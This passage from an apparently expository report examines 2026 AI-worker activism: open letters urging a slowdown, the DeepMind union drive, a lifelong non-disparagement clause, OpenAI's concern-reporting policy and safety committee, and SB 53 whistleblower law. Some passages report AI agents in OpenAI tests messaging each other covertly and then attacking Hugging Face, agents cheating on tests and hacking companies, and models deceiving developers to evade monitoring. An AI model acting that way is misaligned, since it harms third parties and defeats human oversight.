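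An OpenAI employee who posts online as "roon" signed the July statement with a real name, by their own account, and the organisers chose to display the pseudonym because they thought it was cooler. This did no harm here, but it means the organisers knew who was behind at least one pseudonym and decided how that signer would be listed.

### Signing with and against management

OpenAI and Anthropic backed *Pacing the Frontier* on the day it appeared. Anthropic said that it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the same need. OpenAI wrote that the world might have to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Employees of either company who signed were publicly agreeing with their employer, so their ability to sign safely is very little evidence of what would happen to someone who opposed a contract or a launch.

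The anonymity figures fit this. About half the signers of the February letter withheld their names, compared with about a quarter in July. But the two groups worked at different companies, and nearly half of the July signers were at Anthropic, where the chief executive had also signed. Comparing signers from the same company both times would be better.

Fear alone explains the numbers at each company less well. At OpenAI, 96 people signed in February and 330 in July, as one would expect if management's approval mattered. But at Google, 691 signed in February and 191 in July. Google has a huge workforce outside AI and a history of protest over military work. The option of anonymity probably also helped, since many employees were evidently willing to press Google as long as it could not identify them.

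On the day Meta's chief scientist, Zhao, signed the July letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The 62 Meta signers therefore had less support from company leadership than those at Anthropic. Zhao's signature still gave them some protection, because a company that tolerates it would find it awkward to punish an engineer for signing the same letter.

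Support from management can also pressure reluctant employees to sign, as some OpenAI staff reported in November 2023. That is less likely here because roughly nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by the end of the first day, so nobody stood out by abstaining.

At least three of the July signers had left their jobs by the end of October. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and Jasmine Wang was one of three people OpenAI dismissed around 1 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over the company's current military contracts. Three departures among more than 1,300 signers don't show how common retaliation was, and two of the three chose to leave. But Liguori's case shows the limits of a letter that everyone can support. The July letter was a request to Washington,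 so it did nothing for Google staff who objected to a contract their company had already signed.

### Whether the endorsements cost anything

Mowshowitz called *Pacing the Frontier* the most important open letter in years. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement on this scale among bitter rivals was striking and deserved attention. Daniel Kokotajlo became noticeably more hopeful about how AI would turn out, largely because of the letter. On this view, staff had helped make it respectable for frontier developers to say their industry might need to slow down.

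Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers did include people who set the pace of AI development. Other critics suspected the large labs of inviting regulation that would keep smaller competitors out. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) argued that this statement and a rival industry letter in favour of openly released models pointed towards the same future.

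Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the soft wording. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz agreed that the language played down the danger but thought a blunter text would have lost many signers.

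The comments that 70 people left on the first day support him on that. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised part of the Right to Warn letter in 2024, was unsure whether automated research was the right thing to control. All three signed, so the shared text shows only the minimum they could all accept, and the comments are better evidence of what individual employees believed.

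The endorsements are also weak evidence that staff changed anyone's mind. Anthropic had argued in research published in June that the world lacked tools to pace AI deliberately, so the request it endorsed in July was already very close to its own position. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised in its endorsement to delay a model, pay for the tools or admit inspectors. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved. A letter with that demand would have been a better test of the staff's influence, but fewer executives might have signed it.

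### What happened afterwards

Fortune (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training "partly in response to this", in a passage that covered both the letter and the safety incidents that had alarmed researchers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) linked OpenAI's partial pause specifically to the Hugging Face breach. That explanation is more convincing, since the breach exposed a fault in OpenAI's own containment and the letter did not ask for a pause. Pachocki, who had signed the letter, went further than it did in September, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

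In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu connected the letter with a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch". In early September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. In October the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact alongside President Trump, which Kaur describes in *Why are the tech lords so bad at signing their names?* (2026). A voluntary pact falls well short of an international system that could verify a slowdown.

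The breach probably encouraged many people to sign, but it also gave companies and legislators their own reasons to act, so they might have acted without the letter. The actions above do not include a decision that matched the letter's specific request, such as government funding for ways to verify how much AI a lab is training. Such a decision would be the best evidence of the letter's influence.

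### Fear of losing to a competitor

Staff who object to a project often hear that a rival will do it instead. A letter signed by staff at both companies partly answers this, because each side can see that the other has the same doubts. How much that helps depends on what a company gains by going ahead alone.

Suppose two labs can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gains 4, and if both race, each gains 2. If only one slows down, it gains nothing and its rival gains 3. Each lab prefers to slow down if the other does too, so it should slow down if it thinks the chance that the other will is above two-thirds. A letter that raised its estimate of that chance from 50% to 80% would change its decision.

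If racing alone is worth 5, however, a lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does, and learning that the rival is also worried doesn't change that. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same comparison. If outsiders could detect racing and impose a penalty of 3, slowing down would always be the better choice.

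Several signers were counting on the first case. Schulman valued the statement for creating "common knowledge". Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people at different labs, and in China and the United States, saw that the others also wanted to slow down. The request to the government fits the second case, because penalties require an enforcer and tools to detect cheating.

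Through the February letter, staff at Google and OpenAI learned where the others stood, but the letter did not bind the executives negotiating the contracts. Amodei's signature on the July statement was more reassuring to a competitor, because he can slow Anthropic down. The statement offered much less assurance about Meta, given what Zuckerberg was saying, or about Chinese developers. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves.

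### What rivals' staff may lawfully share

Confidentiality agreements limit what employees of competing firms can tell each other while they draft a letter. Unpublished test results are usually trade secrets, so a researcher who shares findings about a dangerous behaviour with a competitor's staff risks dismissal and a lawsuit. Both letters of 2026 used arguments that anyone could make from public information. An outside body with access to several companies could compare the findings without passing them from one lab to another.

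The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private deal among AI companies to delay their products could look like one. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust as an obstacle when they explained why they had signed. Asking the government to act is the safest course, because the Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that competitors may jointly lobby for a law even if it would harm their rivals. Executives could therefore sign the July request with little legal risk.

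The February signers asked for something legally more awkward. Each company could lawfully refuse the Pentagon's terms on its own, and employees who urge their employers to refuse are not making an agreement between the companies. But if the executives of Google and OpenAI had taken "stand together" literally and agreed to refuse jointly, a court might have called it an illegal boycott. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington defence lawyers who had jointly refused court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. The AI companies could have argued that they were acting on principle and not for money, but that would have been harder to argue while they were competing for the same contracts.

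## The union drive at Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London. Some of its staff there are seeking union recognition, which means that the employer agrees to let a union bargain for a defined group of staff. On 12 November 2026 two unions asked a UK government body to step in. The body had not announced a decision by the start of December. If the unions succeed, DeepMind will be the first frontier developer with a recognised union.

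### From letters to a membership drive

In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the division, signed a letter urging the company to end its contracts with military organisations, but the contracts continued. The signers wrote that their concern was not the geopolitics of any particular conflict, according to *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*. Time magazine, which revealed the letter that August, reported that they also wanted a new governance body to keep DeepMind's technology away from military users.

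The union drive began in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Two months later the Financial Times reported that about 300 London staff had sought to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for technology workers.

Staff also kept writing letters. More than 600 employees from across Google signed the April 2026 appeal to Sundar Pichai against classified military work. Within days, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". A spokeswoman said the company was proud to support national security and still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

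About a week after that deal, the CWU and Unite, a large general union, asked Google to recognise them jointly at DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, lists what the workers wanted:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military
- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance
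- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse work on a project on moral grounds

The CWU announced that 98% of voters had backed the bid. Only CWU members at DeepMind had voted, and the union did not publish how many there were, but some headlines reported the result as a vote by DeepMind's workers to unionise. If the CWU had 300 members there, roughly the number who had sought to join a year earlier, 98% would be at most 294 people, or 29% of the 1,000 or so staff the unions wanted to represent. Google replied, correctly, that the staff as a whole had not yet voted.

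One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that a union could restore the leverage employees had when they opposed Project Maven in 2018. The researcher also hoped for a seat in the company's ethics reviews or even on Alphabet's board. The independent body and the right to refuse could mean that staff don't have to organise again to oppose each new contract.

### The talks and the application

The unions gave Google 10 working days to recognise them or agree to mediated negotiations. Google did not grant recognition, but its representatives met several times with employees and the unions. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said senior management had stayed away and left the matter to personnel staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

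On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles recognition disputes in Britain. The organisers emailed all UK staff the same day, urging them to vote in a ballot they expected in the coming months and asking for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". They also hoped UK staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would copy their approach.

Accounts of what happens next differ. Bot Mutiny gives no date for a ballot and describes an application that the committee has yet to decide. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, writes on 1 December of an "upcoming" election, as though it were settled, but the committee had announced no decision by then and the organisers only expected a vote. The number of staff also varies, from roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles to 1,200 in the London office. These may be two groups, or two estimates of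 one group that the committee has yet to define.

### How statutory recognition works in Britain

If an employer with more than 20 workers will not recognise a union voluntarily, the union can use a legal procedure to compel it to do so.

1. The union asks for recognition in writing and names the bargaining unit, the group of staff it wants to bargain for. The employer has 10 working days to reply. The two sides can then negotiate for another 20, or longer if both agree.
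2. If this fails, the union applies to the committee, which checks that union members make up at least 10% of the proposed unit. Two unions that apply together must also show that they would cooperate in bargaining.
3. The two sides have 20 working days to agree on the unit. If they can't, the committee decides, mainly by asking whether the unit is compatible with effective management.
4. If most of the unit already belong to the union, the committee will normally order recognition without a ballot. Otherwise an independent scrutineer runs a secret ballot of everyone in the unit, whether or not they are members.
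5. If the union wins, the employer has to bargain with it. If it loses, it cannot apply again for the same unit for three years.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made two of these steps easier from April 2026. A union no longer has to persuade the committee at the start that most of the unit would probably favour recognition, and has to pass only the membership test. In the ballot, it now needs only a majority of those voting, whereas before it also needed the votes of at least 40% of the whole unit. In a unit of 1,000, for example, a union can now win by 300 votes to 200, but under the old rule it would have needed at least 400 votes in favour.

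The membership test requires 100 members in a unit of 1,000 and 120 in a unit of 1,200. If most of the 300 people who had approached the CWU by April 2025 joined and are in the unit, the unions should pass easily. A ballot is harder to predict. The organisers hope more than half the office will vote, although the law no longer sets a minimum.

The procedure protects people who support the union quietly. A committee official usually compares the union's membership list with the employer's staff list in confidence and reports only the totals, so the employer learns that the union has enough members but not who they are. The secret ballot also protects people who vote against the union.

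Disputes over the bargaining unit can take months. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes one at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, where the two sides disagreed over whether to include managers. The committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to rule by 20 November. That ruling would settle only who was in the unit. DeepMind could face a similar dispute over people who lead research teams. Unlike American law, British law protects supervisors' union activity, but the committee can still leave them out of a unit.

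The committee normally has 10 working days to decide whether to accept an application, and it can take longer. Even if it accepted the DeepMind application on 26 November, the parties would have until 24 December to agree on the bargaining unit. A ballot is therefore unlikely before 2027.

Another part of the new law, in force since the end of October 2026, gives unions a right to seek access to workplaces where they have few or no members. Within days, Google agreed to let Prospect, a union that is not part of the DeepMind application, speak to Google workers across the UK, according to Telecompaper's *Google signs worker access agreement with UK union Prospect*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that the agreement covers recruitment at the King's Cross offices in London. It gives Prospect no right to bargain, which matters to the CWU and Unite because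 an existing recognition agreement with one union normally blocks another union's application for the same staff.

### What recognition would and would not give staff

A union that wins recognition through the committee can require the employer to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but not to reach an agreement. Google could legally refuse to discuss its military contracts, the weapons pledge or an ethics body. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management already argues this, and it is right about the statutory procedure.

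Google could still choose to bargain over more. Collective agreements in Britain are not usually enforceable in court, but individual employment contracts are, and terms from a collective agreement can become part of them. The right to refuse a project is well suited to an individual contract because it concerns what each employee has to do. An engineer with such a clause could sue if Google dismissed them for using it. An ethics body would be harder to secure, because Google could agree to set one up and later close it, just as it withdrew the weapons pledge.

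Several of a union's other benefits do not depend on recognition. Any worker called to a disciplinary hearing can bring a union official, who may put the worker's case and question the evidence. Dismissing someone for union membership, or for union activity at an appropriate time, is automatically unfair from the first day of employment. Most other unfair dismissal claims require two years' service, a requirement that will fall to six months in January 2027. An employee who organises through a union therefore has clearer protection than one who drafts a letter alone, though the employer can still argue that it acted for another reason.

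Recognition also gives union representatives paid time off and lets the union appoint safety representatives, who can inspect the workplace and investigate hazards. If two of them ask, the employer must set up a joint safety committee. Safety representatives are there to protect people at work, so they could take up exhaustion before a product launch or a dangerous robot in a laboratory, but they would have no authority over a model that endangers the public.

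### Whether staff could strike over military work

A British union can call a lawful strike even if the employer does not recognise it, provided it wins a ballot of the members involved and the strike concerns a trade dispute. A trade dispute is one between workers and their own employer that is wholly or mainly about matters such as pay, working conditions, discipline or the allocation of work. Since February 2026, the protection from dismissal for people who join such a strike has had no time limit.

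A strike simply to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract would probably fail this test. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the action because there was no trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union could have created a trade dispute by asking for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

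The DeepMind workers' demand for a right to refuse projects is very close to that suggestion, but it may not be enough. A judge in the House of Lords later warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute by demanding that the employer write the issue into contracts, and Parliament narrowed the definition of a trade dispute in 1982. The workers would have a stronger case if managers had told some of them to work on military systems.

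In May the CWU said its campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. Refusing part of one's job also counts as industrial action, so staff who did this without a ballot could lose their protection.

Supporters of the union think a strike would hurt Google badly. They told Steinhorn that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and that the technology changes too fast to train newcomers easily. They also said that Google worries about losing the researchers and has made no layoffs at DeepMind in years. But a current employee told the BBC that people early in their careers could replace those who left, and other Google staff told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their position. Both could be true, since a company may struggle to replace a hundred senior researchers in a week but manage it over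 two years. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union drive before she left DeepMind, believes AI companies could not withstand a strike but says the staff are not close to one.

### Staff who do not want the union

Google says some employees oppose the union. Press accounts mostly quote its supporters, so little is known about how many employees oppose it or why. About 95% of DeepMind's staff did not sign the 2024 letter, but many may have agreed with it and held back because they were afraid, busy or doubtful that it would work. One employee described colleagues who ask, "It's a big company. What do you expect to change?"

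An employee who supports unions in general could still object to this one on political grounds. A recognised union bargains for everyone in the unit, including people who never joined. This one began as a campaign against contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Some researchers may think democracies should have the best military AI, or may not want a representative at work who takes positions on Gaza. They could decline to join, but only members have a say in what the union campaigns for. The legal limits on bargaining reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a union can still speak publicly about anything.

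Supporters can reply that Google's management also takes political positions when it signs military contracts, and staff do not vote on those contracts. The organisers differ among themselves. One told Steinhorn that their main worry was authoritarian governments in general, including the United States government.

Employees who support the drive say DeepMind first argued that unions are undemocratic. Steinhorn, whose newsletter is sympathetic to unions, dismisses this, saying that unions exist to negotiate for large numbers of people. The objection is partly fair to raise about the May vote, which left out everyone who had not joined the CWU. It is much less fair for a secret ballot of the whole unit, although under the new rules, if only half the unit voted, a union could win with the votes of 26% of the unit.

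The union's choice of issue also affects how useful it would be for raising safety concerns. An engineer who supports defence work but thinks a model has been poorly tested might hesitate to raise this through a union known for opposing the Pentagon. The ethics body and the right to refuse projects could appeal to that engineer more than a demand to cancel particular contracts.

### Sofia Liguori and the lifelong ban on criticism

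Liguori worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. In August 2025 she returned from maternity leave and wrote to her team about Project Nimbus, the cloud contract with Israel. According to Liguori's account in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. She also said that when she posted links to news articles in internal channels, those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a policy on aggressive language.

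She was one of the 600 people who signed the April letter. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, using holiday and sick leave, and resigned on 20 October 2026. In a letter to colleagues, quoted by Biddle, she wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would have "a net positive impact on society". Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, had left earlier that month. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little ability to see what they were, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

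Liguori's contract had a non-disparagement clause that barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. Daniel Kokotajlo had been able to refuse OpenAI's terms because the company presented them when he left, but DeepMind's staff accepted theirs on joining, so Liguori could only comply or break the agreement. She spoke to the BBC anyway, arguing that "talking about facts is not criticizing". She told Breese that she had been prepared for dismissal, but that a lawsuit from one of the world's richest companies was a different kind of risk.

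Her interview prompted colleagues to check their contracts, and many found similar clauses. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens joined an internal discussion, where some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. Staff also petitioned managers to remove it, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

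In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. A spokesperson said that the ban in new contracts no longer continued after employment ended. Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns and its policies against retaliation.

The assurance did not help current employees who wanted to speak publicly, and it left signed contracts unchanged. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that staff wanted the clause deleted from those contracts too, so they would not have to rely on a company statement. Some former OpenAI employees had the same worry in 2024. British law overrides such clauses for some public-interest disclosures, but an employee who criticises a lawful military contract might not qualify. By 1 December, according to Steinhorn, Google was considering changing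 the old contracts as well.

Liguori's decision to break the clause publicly was probably the main cause of these concessions, because colleagues reviewed their contracts only after she had spoken. Their discussion and the press coverage then made the clause harder to defend. The union's role is unclear, though employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may have made management more cautious with the organisers too. Google made concessions on the clause about two weeks after she resigned, while the unions still had no recognition six months after asking for it. But Google lost almost nothing by giving up a clause it said it would not enforce against former staff, whereas recognition would oblige it to negotiate with the unions for years.

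## Reporting policies and safety committees inside AI developers, and the laws behind them

Google responded to complaints about its lifelong ban on criticism partly by pointing to its internal channels for receiving and investigating staff concerns. Outsiders can rarely judge such channels because few AI developers publish the rules. OpenAI has published more of its rules than most. Its employees can raise a safety concern anonymously and without alleging that anyone broke the law, but compliance staff decide whether the concern reaches anyone who could stop a release.

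### One concern under OpenAI's policy

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI learns that a team is about to release a model without a test required by the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. The Raising Concerns Policy dated 12 January 2026 treats an intentional breach of a safety policy as misconduct (OpenAI, 2026). It also lists failure to comply with the framework as an "AI safety concern", which covers any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The missing test could be misconduct or a safety concern, and the engineer may not know whether the team skipped it on purpose.

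The choice matters because OpenAI handles the two differently. An employee can report misconduct to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks that the team taking the case has no conflict of interest, then gathers documents and interviews those involved. It promises an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may contact the employee 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether they have been treated badly for reporting.

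OpenAI prefers that staff raise AI safety concerns in ordinary meetings, but anyone can take one to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance then consults experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already making the decision, or it may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The two-day and 30-day targets and the conflict check are part of the misconduct procedure, so an engineer who reports a safety concern knows only that Compliance will get in touch when its review is over.

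Compliance has to find out whether the right decision makers had enough information, not whether they decided well. If the head of the release team knew about the missing test and chose to go ahead, Compliance could follow the policy and close the concern without anyone running the test.

OpenAI can reply to anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line without learning who they are, and the company says it has no access to metadata that would identify them. But the content of a report can still give away its author, for example if an engineer reports a test that only eight people knew about. The policy defines retaliation broadly and includes isolating someone, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is how a resentful manager would probably describe a poor review.

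OpenAI's staff may also go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. They do not have the same freedom to approach journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets except in disclosures the law protects. According to an appendix for the European Union, the law there sometimes protects people who go public, for instance when they have already reported a problem and nobody acted in time. An engineer in Ireland might therefore be able to tell a newspaper about the missing test when a colleague in San Francisco could not.

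The policy addresses individuals and neither mentions nor forbids joint reports. Its promised protection covers anyone who helps someone else raise a concern, so a colleague who edits the engineer's report should be as safe as the engineer. If five people send one anonymous report, Compliance cannot tell whether one person or five wrote it, so five separate reports would be better evidence. OpenAI also lists the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as a security violation, so employees who coordinate on a private messaging app could themselves face a misconduct allegation.

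### What changed after 2024 and what is still missing

The first version of the policy, which OpenAI (2024) published that October, ran to three pages. The new one has thirteen.

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main contact | Legal team | Compliance team |
| Objection to a launch decision | Goes to the team responsible for the subject | Compliance reviews it and may escalate it |
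| Feedback to the reporter | Case by case, if the reporter gave a name | 30-day target for misconduct; notice when a safety review ends |
| Trying to identify an anonymous reporter | Forbidden | No explicit ban |

Under OpenAI's old rules, an employee who thought a launch was reckless could expect the company to refer the objection to the people planning the launch. Now someone outside that team looks at it. The new rules no longer ban unmasking anonymous reporters, which is a step back because metadata is not the only thing that can identify them. OpenAI may have thought its technical assurance made the ban unnecessary.

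AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the revised policy at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms beforehand, but OpenAI said a revision was already under way, so it is unclear whether AIWI influenced the changes. AIWI still found no way for someone who disagrees with the outcome of a report to appeal or go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. Only the EU appendix requires the reporter's consent before the company shares their identity more widely. The policy's promise not to retaliate may be unenforceable in court because staff at American technology companies usually work at will.

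AIWI advises insiders to see a lawyer before they report anything serious, and it cites research in which people who reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not show that reporting internally is riskier, because if 95 of every 100 whistleblowers tell their employer first, they would make up 95% of the cases even if everyone faced the same risk. A better reason for caution is the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Digital Realty*, which held that the anti-retaliation rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The rule therefore does not protect an employee who reports a securities violation only to the company.

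### What other developers publish

In January 2026 AIWI found that Anthropic had published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's channel is narrower than OpenAI's, because an engineer worried about a danger that the rules do not address would need another route. AIWI thinks the unpublished systems are unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's, which is a reasonable guess.

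AIWI's comparison leaves out Microsoft, which has long published a general code of conduct with an anonymous reporting line. Such codes deal mainly with fraud, harassment and bribery. US law also requires the board audit committee of every listed company, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, to accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting. No federal law guarantees researchers the same access to directors when they doubt a safety test.

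OpenAI's policy does not provide for an ombudsperson. The compliance team does part of that job by tracking concerns and keeping names confidential, but it also decides where a concern goes. Another developer could employ an ombudsperson without announcing it, and outsiders cannot check at companies that keep their policies private.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, so the group cannot stop a release that the leadership wants.

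OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, Sam Altman and the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman led it, and its job was to advise the board (Carrier Management, 2024). By February 2025, OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025). In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which the original nonprofit still controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on condition that the committee belong to the nonprofit's board and be able to halt model releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's.

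Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that a body inside a frontier developer can slow a product down. The public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted, or whether staff concerns prompted either formal request.

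In Not For Private Gain (2026), lawyers at two advocacy groups question whether the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time directors with no publicly known dedicated staff, and all except Kolter also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines which "safety and security" decisions need the committee's approval, so outsiders cannot tell whether these include, for example, the agreement with the Pentagon.

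The Hugging Face breach raises a more basic doubt about whether the committee hears of problems in time. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed as early as May 2026 that AI agents in separate test environments were sending each other messages. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation but has not said whether anyone had told it about the earlier signs. The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because these models were still in testing.

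Ordinary staff don't choose the members of either body. In its September 2024 *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI promised that the committee would have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. That could give worried employees a way to reach the committee, but a team's representative may be its manager. The three dismissed researchers had to use an open letter to write to both bodies in October 2026.

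Other developers have safety bodies too, but staff do not elect those either. Google DeepMind said in April 2025 that an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder, recommended safety measures. In 2023 Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors. This lets the trustees influence the company's general direction, but an engineer worried about next week's release needs someone much closer to the decision.

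### What California's SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the first American law written for whistleblowers at frontier developers. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

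The law protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These are events such as a death caused by a model that has escaped control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.
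- The company has broken the part of SB 53 that governs AI safety, for example by misleading the public about catastrophic risk or by not following its own published safety framework.

An employee who relies on the second ground does not have to show that a catastrophe is likely. Sayidali and colleagues omit this when they say SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. This ground makes the content of the published framework important. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet legal requirements, and said that its older Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one, noting, for instance, that the old one commits OpenAI to having outsiders test its models, while the new one says only that the company "may"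 seek outside input. If OpenAI skipped outside testing, an employee who reported it could struggle to show a breach of SB 53 and might have to argue that the omission created a catastrophic risk.

Covered employees can take their information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not mention journalists, researchers at other companies or independent evaluators.

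Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken. Every quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except any whom that person accuses of wrongdoing. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy promises neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly sharing. The company may do both in practice, and the law requires it to regardless. AIWI also notes that OpenAI opens its anonymous line to everyone, though the law requires this only for covered employees.

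### What an employee can win in court

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than federal labour law does. The employee must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Under the labour board's *Wright Line* test, an employer only has to show that it more likely than not would have done the same. If a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed a researcher anyway for mishandling a document, the company would win under *Wright Line* but should lose under SB 53, since 60% is well short of clear and convincing.

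A court can also order the company to stop retaliating before the case is over, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Before granting one, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. But the order cannot stop a company from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct, so disputes like the one over the OpenAI dismissals could still arise. Employees who win can recover their legal fees. SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million applies to large developers that break the safety rules, but not to violations of the whistleblower sections.

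### Whom SB 53 leaves out

Suppose twelve people at a large developer write to the Attorney General and their head of department, warning that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Six of them test models for such risks, three build product features, one is a recruiter and two are contractors.

SB 53 clearly covers the six testers. The three product engineers and the recruiter would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. They would be safer if the letter said that the company was ignoring its published framework than if it said only that the model was dangerous. The two contractors have the least protection, so a company that wanted to break up the group could start with them. Amendments removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower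 provisions, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

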